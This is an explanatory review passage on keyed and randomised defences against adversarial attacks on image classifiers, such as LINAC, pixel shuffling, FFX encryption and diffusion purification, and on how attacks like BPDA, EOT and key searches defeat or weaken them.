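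When networks share the same starting weights, a unit tends to keep the same role from one image to the next. *Deep Learning on Implicit Neural Representations of Shapes* (2023) provides direct evidence from networks fitted to 3D objects. It used a procedure that searches for the best matching between the units of two networks. When the networks had the same starting weights, the best matching left every unit in its place, even if the networks represented different shapes. *How to Train Neural Field Representations* (2023) compared shared and separate starting weights on classification and found that shared ones consistently gave higher accuracy. Both studies looked at fitted weights, but the argument carries over to activations because the weights determine them.

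Rusu and colleagues present it as a new observation that a common start is useful, but they report no accuracy for a classifier trained without one. In their closest test, they keep the trained classifier and encode the test images with wrong keys, which reduces its accuracy to about 30% on average.

A shared start may matter less as fitting goes on. According to *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification* (2025), images become harder to classify from their fitted weights as those weights move away from the shared start. This doesn't seem to be a problem for LINAC at the lengths tested, since its clean accuracy kept rising up to 50 epochs. The shared start also doesn't need to group images by class. In *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed in Task-Induced Implicit Neural Representation Weight Spaces?* (2026), Guo, He and colleagues studied a system that also learns the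 starting weights. They found that the fitted weights did not cluster by class, although a classifier could still tell the classes apart. It is probably enough that each weight means roughly the same thing in every image.

This also lets a short key control the whole encoding. The seed selects the 256 features that LINAC uses to represent every picture, and the classifier learns to classify from those features.

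### What the encoding loses

The activation image is lossy, even though it contains 262,144 numbers, about 85 times as many as the original. The loss comes mainly from stopping the fitting after 320 steps, before the small network has reproduced the details. The network has enough capacity, with roughly 269,000 weights to represent 3,072 colour values.

Rusu and colleagues ran the fitted networks through to their final output and compared the reconstructed images with the originals. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, the squared error summed over the three colours averaged 0.04325 per pixel. If this is in the standardised units used for fitting, it corresponds to about 0.12 standard deviations per colour value, or very roughly eight levels out of 255, which is about the size of the usual L-infinity perturbation budget. The errors are uneven, and the object is sometimes still recognisable in the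 difference images they show, probably because the missing part is largely fine detail. They also show that a different key produces different errors.

Adversarial noise is often fine-grained too, so the encoding may remove some of it. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, propose this explanation for classifiers that read fitted weights. They describe the fitting as a "scrubber" that reproduces the overall picture but not the perturbation. But the fitting can't be a complete defence, because an attacker can change the coarse patterns that the network does learn, and in later tests they found attacks that worked.

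Although it loses information, the encoding is deterministic, so the same image and key always produce the same activation image.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Changing one pixel has a much wider effect in LINAC than in a block shuffle. The changed colour enters one batch in each epoch and alters the weight update from that batch. The altered weights then affect every later update, so a change to one pixel can alter the activations across the whole picture.

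To follow this effect backwards, an attacker has to differentiate through the training of the small network. For plain gradient descent with learning rate μ, step s updates the weights by

$$\phi_{s+1} = \phi_s - \mu \nabla_\phi \ell_s(\phi_s, x)$$

where ℓ is the loss on that step's batch. The dependence of the weights on the image then follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\phi_{s+1}}{dx} = \big(I - \mu \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\ell_s\big)\frac{d\phi_s}{dx} - \mu \nabla^2_{\phi x}\ell_s$$

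The starting weights don't depend on the image, so the derivative of the weights with respect to the image begins at zero. Each step multiplies it by a matrix of second derivatives and adds a new term. Adam makes the formula longer because it also keeps running averages of past gradients. After 320 multiplications, the early terms may have shrunk to almost nothing or grown extremely large.

Shor and colleagues encountered both high memory use and instability in their own, different system. They fitted 3D shapes in 500 steps, and differentiating through all 500 would have required 85 gigabytes of graphics memory. Small greyscale images needed only ten steps, but an attack that differentiated through all ten was weaker than attacks that went through five at a time. They attribute this to vanishing gradients.

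Memory is less of an obstacle for LINAC. By a rough calculation, storing the weights and Adam's two running averages for all 320 steps takes about one gigabyte per image, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. An attacker with the key could therefore try the full computation, or use BPDA and replace only the backward pass. For BPDA, he would have to train a stand-in, because the identity function can't turn an image's three channels into the encoding's 256. Without the key, he can't carry out even the first step of the fitting correctly.

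### Accuracy and cost

The defended classifier reaches 93.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best comparison is the block-shuffling classifier that Rusu and colleagues trained with the same network and procedure, which reached about 97%. LINAC therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, more than block shuffling does but far less than early forms of adversarial training did. Rusu and colleagues chose this level in advance to match the 93% clean accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifiers of the time.

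Encoding one small image takes 10,240 single-pixel backward passes through the small network. Rusu and colleagues found that this takes as much computation as classifying the image with the WideResNet-70-16, so LINAC roughly doubles the computation needed for both training and use, even with a very large classifier. With a smaller classifier, the encoding would take most of the computation.

The computation also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so ten epochs would take 49 times as many passes. Rusu and colleagues leave larger images for future work and suggest saving time by stopping as soon as the loss is low enough, or by using implicit representations that are quicker to fit. The networks for different images share no weights after the first step, but they still run well in parallel.

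### Choosing when to stop and which layer to use

The number of epochs and the recorded layer control how much of the picture reaches the classifier. Rusu and colleagues varied each setting while keeping the others fixed. The table gives accuracies in percent for perturbations of up to 8/255 in L-infinity norm and 0.5 in L2 norm. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, computed on an adversarially trained network without LINAC and then applied to the defended classifier.

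| Setting | Clean accuracy | Under L-infinity attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epochs (K = 2)** | | | |
| 5 | 85.74 | 49.01 | 70.65 |
| 10 (chosen) | 93.08 | 44.06 | 74.19 |
| 15 | 94.59 | 40.86 | 75.69 |
| 20 | 95.41 | 38.56 | 76.28 |
| 25 | 95.66 | 37.63 | 76.42 |
| 50 | 95.87 | 35.90 | 78.06 |
| **Layer (10 epochs)** | | | |
| K = 0 | 50.32 | 36.63 | 42.17 |
| K = 1 | 86.92 | 44.55 | 67.26 |
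| K = 2 (chosen) | 93.08 | 44.06 | 74.19 |
| K = 3 | 95.07 | 43.99 | 78.53 |
| K = 4 | 95.49 | 42.83 | 81.03 |

Increasing the fitting from 5 epochs to 50 raises clean accuracy by ten points but lowers accuracy under the L-infinity attack by thirteen. Accuracy under the L2 attack rises, mostly in line with clean accuracy. As a share of clean accuracy, it stays between 80% and 82%, while the share for L-infinity falls from 57% to 37%. This fits the idea that stopping early filters out some of the noise, at least for L-infinity attacks.

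The choice of layer affects L-infinity robustness less, except that the first layer is nearly useless for classification. Only one set of weights separates that layer from the coordinates, and those weights probably change too little during fitting to carry much information about the image. Rusu and colleagues chose K = 2 because it was the lowest layer that met their target for clean accuracy, and 10 epochs as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

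They describe the results as largely insensitive to the depth of the small network and to the number of wave frequencies. They are clearly right about frequencies, since changing F from 3 to 10 changed no column by more than two points. Depth matters more than they suggest. Going from three hidden layers to eight lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 90.41% and accuracy under the L2 attack from 80.40% to 70.08%, though the L-infinity figure barely changed. Three layers did better than the chosen five in every column. However, in a three-layer network, K = 2 is the last hidden layer and the colours are a weighted sum of its activations, which might make the encoding easier to approximate for an attacker who knew about LINAC.

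The table is useful for comparing clean accuracies, but it is weak evidence about which settings would best resist an attacker who adapts to the defence, because the attack was computed without reference to LINAC. The same attack left the block-shuffling classifier with 31.19% accuracy in L-infinity and 77.80% in L2, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Rusu and colleagues attacked it with a trained substitute for the shuffle.

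In a separate, more informative control, Rusu and colleagues set K to 5, the output layer, and fitted each network for 100 epochs. The encoding then became an accurate copy of the original image in its three colours. Clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, close to that of an undefended classifier, but BPDA attacks succeeded and the defence offered no robustness. This is as expected, since a precise copy looks the same whichever key produced it. Fitting a network to the image therefore does not protect the classifier by itself. The control changed both the layer and the number of epochs, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

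### Hindrance without a claim of robustness

Rusu and colleagues introduce LINAC "without making any claims of robustness about our defended classifier", and they call their measurements "apparent robustness" throughout. This caution was justified, because when they replaced the encoding with a trained layer and attacked that layer and the classifier together, PGD reduced their combined accuracy to 0%. So the classifier is as easy to fool as an undefended one. Their best attack without the key reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 35.32% in L-infinity and 61.23% in L2.

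Rusu, Calian and colleagues provide the trained classifier in *LINAC*, a public code repository, and invite other researchers to evaluate it. The paper's appendix prints the private key, so a tester can measure the defence with and without it. No other group appears to have published an evaluation, reproduction or extension of the method. The original tests used low-resolution images and the encoding takes a lot of computation, which may have put people off.

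*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) cites LINAC as a way to strengthen keyed defences but points out that nobody had tested it on a large dataset such as ImageNet. For their own ImageNet defence, they returned to shuffling pixels within blocks and also kept some of the classifier's weights secret. *IRAD* (2023) also builds an implicit representation of each image, but uses it to resample the image at slightly shifted positions chosen by a trained network, and has no secret seed.

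The closest later research concerns classifiers that take fitted weights as input. Shor and colleagues, who do not cite LINAC, studied fitting as an accidental source of protection, with no key. Kim and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know the starting weights, and this attacker still reduced the accuracy of most of their classifiers to almost zero.

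## What an attacker gains by knowing the seed

An attacker who learns the key of a keyed defence can run the defended classifier on any image. The transformation is then an ordinary preprocessing step that the attacker knows, and how much it still hinders the attack depends on the kind of transformation. Defences that draw new random numbers for every image also have seeds, but an attacker can often defeat them without learning the seeds.

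### A known shuffle or flip

A pixel shuffle offers no resistance once its order is known. The attacker shuffles the image, computes the gradient on the shuffled version, and moves each gradient value back to where its pixel value came from:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b(v_k)} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b'(k)}$$

In the earlier example of a 2 by 2 block, v began with 7, so the gradient for the first shuffled value belongs to the seventh original value, the red value of the bottom left pixel. Shuffling doesn't change the size of a perturbation, so PGD with the key is the same as PGD on an undefended network that takes shuffled pictures as input. The network has had no adversarial training, and there is no obvious reason why training on shuffled pictures would make it harder to fool.

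AprilPyone and Kiya report no attack that uses the correct key, but results from less informed attackers still apply, because an attacker who holds both the key and the weights can do everything they can. The query attacks of November 2020 succeeded on more than 99% of images against a shuffling model with its correct key in place, and an attacker with the key and weights could run them on his own copy of the model. Rusu and colleagues used a trained substitute to reduce the accuracy of their own shuffling classifier to 0% without the key, so its accuracy against an attacker with the key is also 0%.

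For bit flipping, the derivative is −1 wherever the key reverses a value and 1 elsewhere, so an attacker who knows the key only has to correct the gradient's sign at the reversed values. AprilPyone and Kiya ran the closest published test to a known-key attack. They searched for a flipping pattern close to the true one and ran PGD with it. The attack succeeded on 77.76% of images, compared with 4.64% for a randomly guessed key.

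A rough calculation shows why a nearly correct pattern is good enough. Let g be the true gradient with respect to the image, and suppose the attacker knows its values except for the signs that depend on the key. If he has the right sign at a share a of the positions, and the gradient is about as large at the wrong positions as at the right ones, a full step of size ε raises the loss by approximately

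$$(2a - 1)\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A random pattern gets half the signs right and gains nothing, while one that is 90% right gains 80% as much as the true key. The real attack is harder, because a wrong pattern also gives the classifier the wrong image and so changes the gradient itself. But the loss of secrecy is gradual, and a defender can't treat a partly leaked pattern as still secret.

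### Lookup tables

FFX encryption is harder to differentiate, since it replaces half the values with entries from a scrambled table. Thermometer encoding also replaces each pixel value with a code, but its table is public. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code jumps as the brightness crosses each level, so it has no useful gradient, and the proposers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth ramp in place of each jump and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

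That trick depends on the order of the codes, since a brighter pixel's code always has more ones. FFX's outputs have no such order, and no smooth function approximates its table. However, an attacker with the key and the password can still confine every change to the half of the values that FFX leaves unchanged.

The attacker can also use the table directly. At a budget of 8/255, he can change a pixel value of 100 to any of the 17 values from 92 to 108, and he can look up what the classifier would receive for each. Since the encrypted values are scattered between 0 and 999, those 17 entries will typically span nearly nine-tenths of the range. He can therefore shift an encrypted value much further than he could shift the same value in an undefended classifier. This would make FFX worse than no defence if the network relies on the encrypted values. If the network has learned to ignore them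 because they are erratic, he can concentrate on the unencrypted half. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test either attack.

### Encodings that run an optimisation

LINAC, which fits a small network to every image, resembles two other defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked with full knowledge. PixelDefend uses a generative model, trained on what typical images look like, to search for a more typical image close to the input. Its proposers dismissed an attack through the whole search because the gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get around this and reduced the accuracy of a 95% accurate CIFAR-10 classifier to 9%, compared with the 46% that the proposers claimed. Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image that a generator can produce, was the only one of the seven defences that they broke only partly. Their attack on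 it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

An attacker using BPDA against LINAC has to train a model to approximate the encoding, because the encoding looks nothing like the input. With the key, the attacker can encode as many images as they like for training data.

A gradient-free attack would be even simpler. Rusu and colleagues used Square, a random search over changes to the image, with 10,000 evaluations and 10 restarts. Against a classifier protected by heavy JPEG compression, Square reduced accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 27.48% for PGD with BPDA. An attacker with LINAC's key could run Square without computing any gradients, and the extra computation for the encoding would hardly be an obstacle.

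### The missing test of LINAC

Rusu and colleagues describe the seed in their abstract as "necessary information for stronger generic attacks". None of the paper's tables includes an attack that uses the true key, so the evidence for this claim is indirect.

The best evidence comes from attacks in which the attacker trains classifiers with LINAC and his own keys. Adversarial examples computed on any one of ten such classifiers reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to about 82% at 8/255. Examples computed on an ordinary network without LINAC reduced it to 81.91%. An attacker who knew the whole algorithm except the seed therefore gained no advantage over one who ignored the defence if he used only one of these classifiers, but using all ten together reduced accuracy to 75.64%.

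The classifier has no robustness without the lossy encoding, so the encoding must be hindering the attacks. The encoding discards detail and is hard to differentiate, and an attack with the true key is the only direct way to separate these effects from the effect of secrecy. If that attack reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, the seed's secrecy would be providing most of the protection. If accuracy stayed at about 35%, as it did under the best attack without the key, the protection would come from the loss of detail or the difficulty of the optimisation, and keeping the seed secret would add little.

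An attacker who has the key can do at least as well as the best attack without it, since they can run that attack too. No one has measured how much better they would do.

A successful attack that uses the key would not prove that attackers need it, because someone might later find an equally strong attack that works without it, as Rusu and colleagues did for the block shuffle.

### Randomness that changes with every image

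Many defences use fresh randomness instead of a fixed key. Some alter the image, while *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) proposes adding new noise to the network's weights or choosing a network at random for each query. The attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn.

Plain PGD does badly here because it computes each gradient under one draw, and the next draw may call for a different step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead raises the average loss over all the transformations t that the defence might use. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n draws of his own:

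$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

An attacker doesn't need the defender's random draw because his own draws come from the same distribution. A perturbation that fools the classifier under 95% of a large sample of his draws should fool it about 95% of the time in use.

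Knowing the draw could still help, because he would then have to beat only one version of the classifier. The most he could gain is the gap between the two sides of this inequality:

$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\max_{\delta} L(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw, while on the right he sees each draw before choosing a perturbation to suit it. The gap is small when one perturbation works for nearly every draw, and large when different draws are vulnerable to different perturbations.

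Random resizing seems to belong to the first group. It enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330, then pads it with zeros at a random position to make a 331×331 square. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position, fewer than the number of possible 14-bit keys. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed the defence used a small set of fixed combinations and left an ImageNet classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. The paper called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible".

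Athalye and colleagues ran an EOT attack anyway, drawing new combinations throughout so that the perturbation couldn't overfit to a fixed set as the earlier one had. The attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. It also made the classifier choose the attackers' target class every time, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on ten draws out of ten. Knowing the draw in advance could hardly have helped an attack that already met this standard.

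The attacker needs few random draws for each step. Another defence switches off randomly chosen units in the network, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients at each step.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three more defences. One averages predictions over 30 random crops, one takes a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies, and one adds noise to every pixel before smoothing the image or reducing its colour depth. Combinations of BPDA and EOT defeated all three. However, the attacks needed more steps or larger perturbations when the defences used more randomness, and Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could protect a system whose attackers have to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds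 instead of one. Their view seems right wherever the attacker can prepare an image in advance. Computing a few extra gradients per step adds far less work than a large key is supposed to add.

### Averaging over guessed keys

EOT works poorly when the transformation is fixed and secret. AprilPyone and Kiya's attack on pixel shuffling succeeded on 1.70% of images with 30 guessed keys and on 3.30% with one.

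When a defence uses fresh randomness, its classifier has to work under every draw, so an attacker can target the deployed system by attacking the average over draws. A keyed classifier has learned only one transformation, so an average over keys does not describe the deployed system.

The averaging also destroys information. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gradient at the classifier's input is the same under every key. Under bit flipping, each position's gradient keeps its sign for half the keys and reverses it for the other half, so the average over all keys is zero. Under shuffling, each gradient value in a block is equally likely to end up at any position, so the average is the same across the block. From that average, the attacker learns at most whether to make the whole block brighter or darker.

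The gradients from thirty keys don't cancel exactly, but what remains is largely random. PGD makes this worse because it uses only the sign of each gradient value, so even a tiny random remainder produces a full-sized step.

This would also explain why averaging lowered the attack's success rate against bit flipping, from 4.64% to 1.58%, but raised it against FFX, from 1.96% to 5.24%. FFX leaves half the values unchanged and reverses no signs, so the gradients from different keys partly align. The differences are only a few percentage points, though, and some may be due to chance.

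### Diffusion purification when the noise is known

Diffusion-based purification depends much more heavily on the draw than random resizing does. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The defence first adds noise of its own, in the hope of drowning out the adversarial perturbation, and then uses the model to clean the picture before classification. The first step mixes the image with random Gaussian noise z:

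$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

The factor ᾱ falls as the defender adds more noise. The model then removes the noise in many small steps. The DDPM variant adds a little fresh noise at each step, while DDIM adds none after the defender's initial noise.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested several purifiers on CIFAR-10, including DiffPure, the best known, and GDMP, a related method. The table gives accuracy in percent under L-infinity attacks of 20 PGD steps, with either one draw of the noise or ten averaged draws per step.

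| | DiffPure | GDMP | DDPM version | DDIM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.26 | 91.80 | 85.94 | 88.38 |
| PGD, one draw | 69.04 | 53.13 | 60.25 | 54.59 |
| PGD, ten draws averaged (EOT) | 55.96 | 40.97 | 47.27 | 42.19 |

Averaging helps the attacker by 12 to 13 points, but all four classifiers keep more than 40% accuracy, far more than random resizing did.

Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use, as if the attacker had learned the generator's seed. The DDIM version lost almost all its resistance when the attacker knew the noise from the mixing step, its only source of randomness. The DDPM version kept a good deal of its robustness in that case and collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise from the cleaning steps.

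They conclude that the purifiers are poor at removing adversarial perturbations and resist attacks mainly because the attacker can't tell which direction would be most damaging under the next draw. EOT finds the most damaging direction on average, but the gradients vary so much between draws that this direction can be far from the most damaging one for any particular draw, so the gap in the inequality above is wide. They suggest separately improving the purifier by training it on adversarial perturbations, so that the defence depends less on the hidden noise.

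A test by Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, seems to show the opposite. They reset the seed before every prediction so that DiffPure always added the same initial noise. Its accuracy under attack was 67%, compared with 88% for the normal random version. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the random version. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, not the randomness.

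The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness and fixed only that, but Liu and colleagues count the cleaning steps as a second source. If the noise in the cleaning steps still varied in the 2023 test, the attacker knew only some of the random values. Liu and colleagues' DDPM version also kept much of its robustness against an attacker with such partial knowledge.

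The attack in the 2023 test was also weak. It left the random version with 88% accuracy, close to what Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure with no attack, while their own attack with ten averaged draws reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 55.96%. An attack that barely affects the random version can't show how much of its robustness comes from randomness. The result with three noise patterns has a similar problem, since an attacker who knew the three seeds could average over them. Liu and colleagues' test is a better guide to what a leaked seed would do, because its attacker knew all the noise.

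Fixing the seed made little difference to the other two defences that Lucas and colleagues tested. One adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an energy-based model, which scores how typical an image is. The other, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. Under PGD, the fixed and random versions of smoothing became equally accurate once the vote included about five copies. The result of a vote over many copies depends little on the particular noise added to each, so an attacker gains little by knowing the seed.

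### Repeated attempts

An attacker can submit the same image to a random defence repeatedly and hope for a different draw, which doesn't work against a fixed defence. If the classifier gets an image right with probability p each time, it gets the image right N times in a row with probability p^N. At 99% per attempt, that probability falls to about 37% after 100 attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the predicted label and does no optimisation between attempts.

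They measured the effect on randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the version with fixed noise, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used. The images contained no adversarial perturbation, so an attacker could cause errors just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

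Lucas and colleagues state that the random version can never do better than the fixed one, which is true on average over images and draws of the fixed noise but not for every image. If the fixed noise pushes an image over a decision boundary, the image is misclassified every time, whereas a random defence would sometimes classify it correctly. Fixing the seed therefore protects most images against repeated attempts, but not all. It also helps attackers who build a perturbation from the classifier's answers, because the answers no longer vary from one query to the next. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against such attacks.

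Measured success against random defences depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a perturbed image fools the classifier half the time. Athalye and colleagues, testing random resizing, required an image to fool the classifier ten times out of ten, and by that rule the attack would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Sharad and colleagues define success by a game that allows only one final attempt for each original image, which gives 50%. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the figure is 99.9%. This last rule suits an attacker who can keep uploading a banned picture until it gets past a filter. A single attempt is more realistic where a failure would raise an alarm.

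### Where the random numbers come from

Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows all the noise, which is realistic only if the attacker can learn or predict the state of the generator that produces it. Of these groups, only Sharad and colleagues make the generator part of their security argument. Their defence draws a new random key for every image and expands it into noise with a cryptographic generator. They call it crucial that the key have high entropy, meaning that it must be one of a very large number of equally likely values.

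A defence that seeded its noise from the time of day in seconds would have only 86,400 possible seeds. An attacker who knew roughly when the classifier would process an image could narrow these to a handful and tailor the attack to the exact noise. An attack that works about half the time against a purifier whose output depends on the noise drawn could then work nearly every time, though knowing the seed would make hardly any difference against random resizing.

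An attacker who controls the random number generator doesn't have to predict its output. He could make it repeat a draw that suits his image, and he could also undermine the guarantee that comes with randomised smoothing. For that guarantee, the defender estimates from the votes how far an image can change before the majority switches, assuming that the noise is independent and Gaussian. If the generator returned unusually small noise, the votes would be more unanimous than they should be, and the defender would certify more robustness than the classifier has.

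Fixed keys need good random numbers too. Rusu and colleagues' 64-bit key could take about 1.8 × 10^19 values. To generate it, they seeded the random number generator in NumPy, a standard numerical library, with 42 and took the first 64-bit integer. They used the same key for their block-shuffling classifier. This is harmless in research that publishes the key. If a deployed product generated its key this way, an attacker who tried NumPy's seeds in order from 0 would find it on the 43rd guess.

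## Searching for the key

A classifier trained under one key is inaccurate under most others. Keyed defences rely on this, but it also lets an attacker with a copy of the classifier test a guess at the key. The attacker transforms some labelled images with the guessed key, runs the classifier on them and counts the correct answers.

An attacker can test a guessed key for a modern cipher in a similar way, since the right key turns the message into readable text. But a key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of nonsense as a key with half its bits wrong, so the attacker has to try keys one by one. If a classifier's accuracy rises as the guess gets closer to the true key, the attacker can start with a bad guess and improve it in small steps.

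### Guessing at random

Rusu and colleagues tested whether different LINAC keys might encode images so similarly that a wrong key would work. They drew 100,000 keys at random and used each to encode 100 test images for the defended classifier. Mean accuracy was around 30% and the best random key reached 57%, compared with over 93% for the true key.

The 57% probably overstates the key's accuracy. With only 100 images per key, a key whose real accuracy is 30% will often score 25% or 35% by chance, and the luckiest of 100,000 such keys would score about 50%. Since 57% is higher than that, some keys seem to be slightly better than others, but much of the top scores is due to luck. The top scores were also of little use to the attacker. Rusu and colleagues trained their ten surrogate classifiers with the ten best keys, and adversarial examples from the surrogate with the 57% key did no more damage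 than examples from the other nine.

Fitting LINAC's small network to one image takes roughly 17 billion arithmetic operations, so trying every key (all 2^64 seeds) on one image each would take about 3 × 10^29. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need around ten million years. Using fewer images wouldn't save the attacker much, because most wrong keys already fail on the first or second.

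AprilPyone and Kiya also tried random guessing, but with a much weaker test of each guess. In one version, the attacker tried keys on a single image, up to a limit of 20,000 queries, and stopped at the first key under which the classifier labelled that image correctly. Since wrong keys gave average accuracies of 12% to 20% in later tests by Kiya and colleagues, this search would typically stop after five to eight guesses with a key no better than any other. In the other version, the attacker had the weights and scored each key by its accuracy on a batch of images, a sounder test. Neither version found a useful key.

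### How many keys there are to search

The number of keys an attacker has to consider is at most

$$N = \min(S, D)$$

where S is the number of possible seeds and D is the number of distinct transformations. For a 4 by 4 colour block, a 64-bit seed sets the limit for shuffling, while the number of patterns sets it for bit flipping.

Small blocks have too few keys to be safe. An attacker who can classify 10,000 small images a second, a modest rate for one graphics card, can test all 924 flipping patterns of a 2 by 2 block on 100 images each in under ten seconds. Testing all 479 million shuffles of a block that size on one image each would take about 13 hours, plus a little more time to check the surviving guesses. Testing the flipping patterns of a 4 by 4 block would take about a century on one card, or a year on a hundred cards.

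A predictable starting number, such as the 42 behind Rusu and colleagues' test key, makes S far smaller.

The search is also shorter if an approximate key is good enough. A flipping pattern for a 4 by 4 block reverses 24 of the block's 48 values, and 76,753 patterns are within two swaps of the true one, so they match it in at least 44 of the 48 positions. If any of these would work, a random search needs about 420 million guesses on average instead of 32 trillion, which cuts the time from a century to roughly half a day.

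### Improving a guess one swap at a time

AprilPyone and Kiya's second search doesn't look for the seed at all. Seeds that differ by one produce unrelated patterns, so a nearly correct seed is worthless. The attacker searches for the pattern that the seed generates, which is the ordering v for pixel shuffling or the list r of zeros and ones for the other two methods:

1. Generate a starting pattern from a random key.
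2. Transform a batch of 128 labelled images with this pattern and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.
3. Swap two entries of the pattern and measure the accuracy again. Keep the swap if accuracy has improved, and undo it otherwise.
4. Do the same for every other pair of entries, which completes one round.
5. After ten rounds, run PGD on the classifier using the final pattern.

A 4 by 4 colour block has 48 values, so each round compares 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs, and ten rounds take 11,280 comparisons. If each comparison uses 128 images, the search needs about 1.4 million classifications. At 10,000 classifications a second, it would take about two and a half minutes.

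The table gives the success rates, in percent, of attacks that used the estimated keys on CIFAR-10 models with 4 by 4 blocks. AprilPyone and Kiya's main success rates count only images that the classifier originally got right, but they don't say whether these rates do too.

| Method | Random search, one image | Random search, batch | Swap search | Inverse transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 3.80 | 4.45 | 3.70 | 3.87 |
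| Bit flipping | 3.50 | 3.82 | 77.76 | 78.22 |
| FFX encryption | 1.70 | 1.23 | 3.27 | Not reported |

The swap search broke bit flipping and made no real difference to the other two. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the attack requires the weights, but their own white-box threat model gives the attacker those. They also point out that each key belongs to one model, so the attacker can't reuse the result, but a search that takes minutes is easy to repeat for the next model.

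### Why the search worked only on bit flipping

Accuracy under random wrong keys would have suggested the opposite result, since bit flipping had the lowest accuracy and shuffling the highest. Low accuracy under wrong keys shows that a random guess is useless, but an attacker searching for the key also needs to know how accuracy changes from one guess to the next.

AprilPyone and Kiya don't explain the difference, but some counting makes it less surprising. A random flipping pattern has about half its positions right. On average, it wrongly reverses 12 values and fails to reverse 12 others. Swapping a position from one group with a position from the other corrects both, so 12 such swaps lead to the exact key. At the start, 144 of the 1,128 possible swaps are of this kind, another 144 make the pattern worse, and the rest leave the number of errors unchanged. Each corrected position restores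 the true value at one place in every block of every image, whatever the pattern does elsewhere, so the improvements should add up fairly steadily.

A random ordering of 48 values has on average only one value in the right place. Reaching the true order typically takes at least 44 swaps, and only about 47 of the 1,128 possible first swaps put another value where it belongs. Moving from one correct value to two leaves the picture as scrambled as before, so the attacker is unlikely to notice any benefit on a batch of 128 images, where the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.8 percentage points. A nearly correct shuffle probably does work well, as a nearly correct flipping pattern does, but a search that starts from a random ordering has no visible gains in accuracy to guide it.

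This result owes more to the weak search than to the strength of the shuffle. Loss would guide the search more finely than accuracy because almost every swap changes it a little. An attacker could also use more images or restart from several random orders. AprilPyone and Kiya report none of these improvements. Rusu and colleagues broke their own shuffling classifier with a trained substitute that never recovers the key, so the weights contain enough information to defeat the shuffle.

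FFX encryption uses the same kind of 0-1 pattern as bit flipping, so the same counting applies to its positions, but it also has a password, which determines the table of encrypted values. If the attacker assumes the wrong password, even a perfect pattern gives the classifier wrong values at half the positions, and a swap that corrects two positions improves the input at only one of them. The attacker could also try to recover the table by changing its 256 entries one at a time and watching the accuracy. This might be easier than it sounds, because every entry applies to many pixels in many images, but the published test didn't include it. The 3.27% is therefore weak evidence of how FFX would hold up against an attacker who searched for both secrets.

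### The inverse transformation attack

An attacker with an estimated key can also use it in the inverse transformation attack, perturbing the transformed image instead of the original and then undoing the transformation. AprilPyone and Kiya tried this attack on shuffling in May 2020 with a guessed key.

This time they used the patterns from the swap search. They describe the attack's success rate as very low for both shuffling and bit flipping, but their table of results gives 78.22% for bit flipping. The table is almost certainly right. Flipping and shuffling preserve the size of every change, so PGD takes equivalent steps whether it works on the original image or the transformed one. The results of the two attacks should therefore differ only because PGD starts from random points, and the success rates for each method differ by less than half a percentage point.

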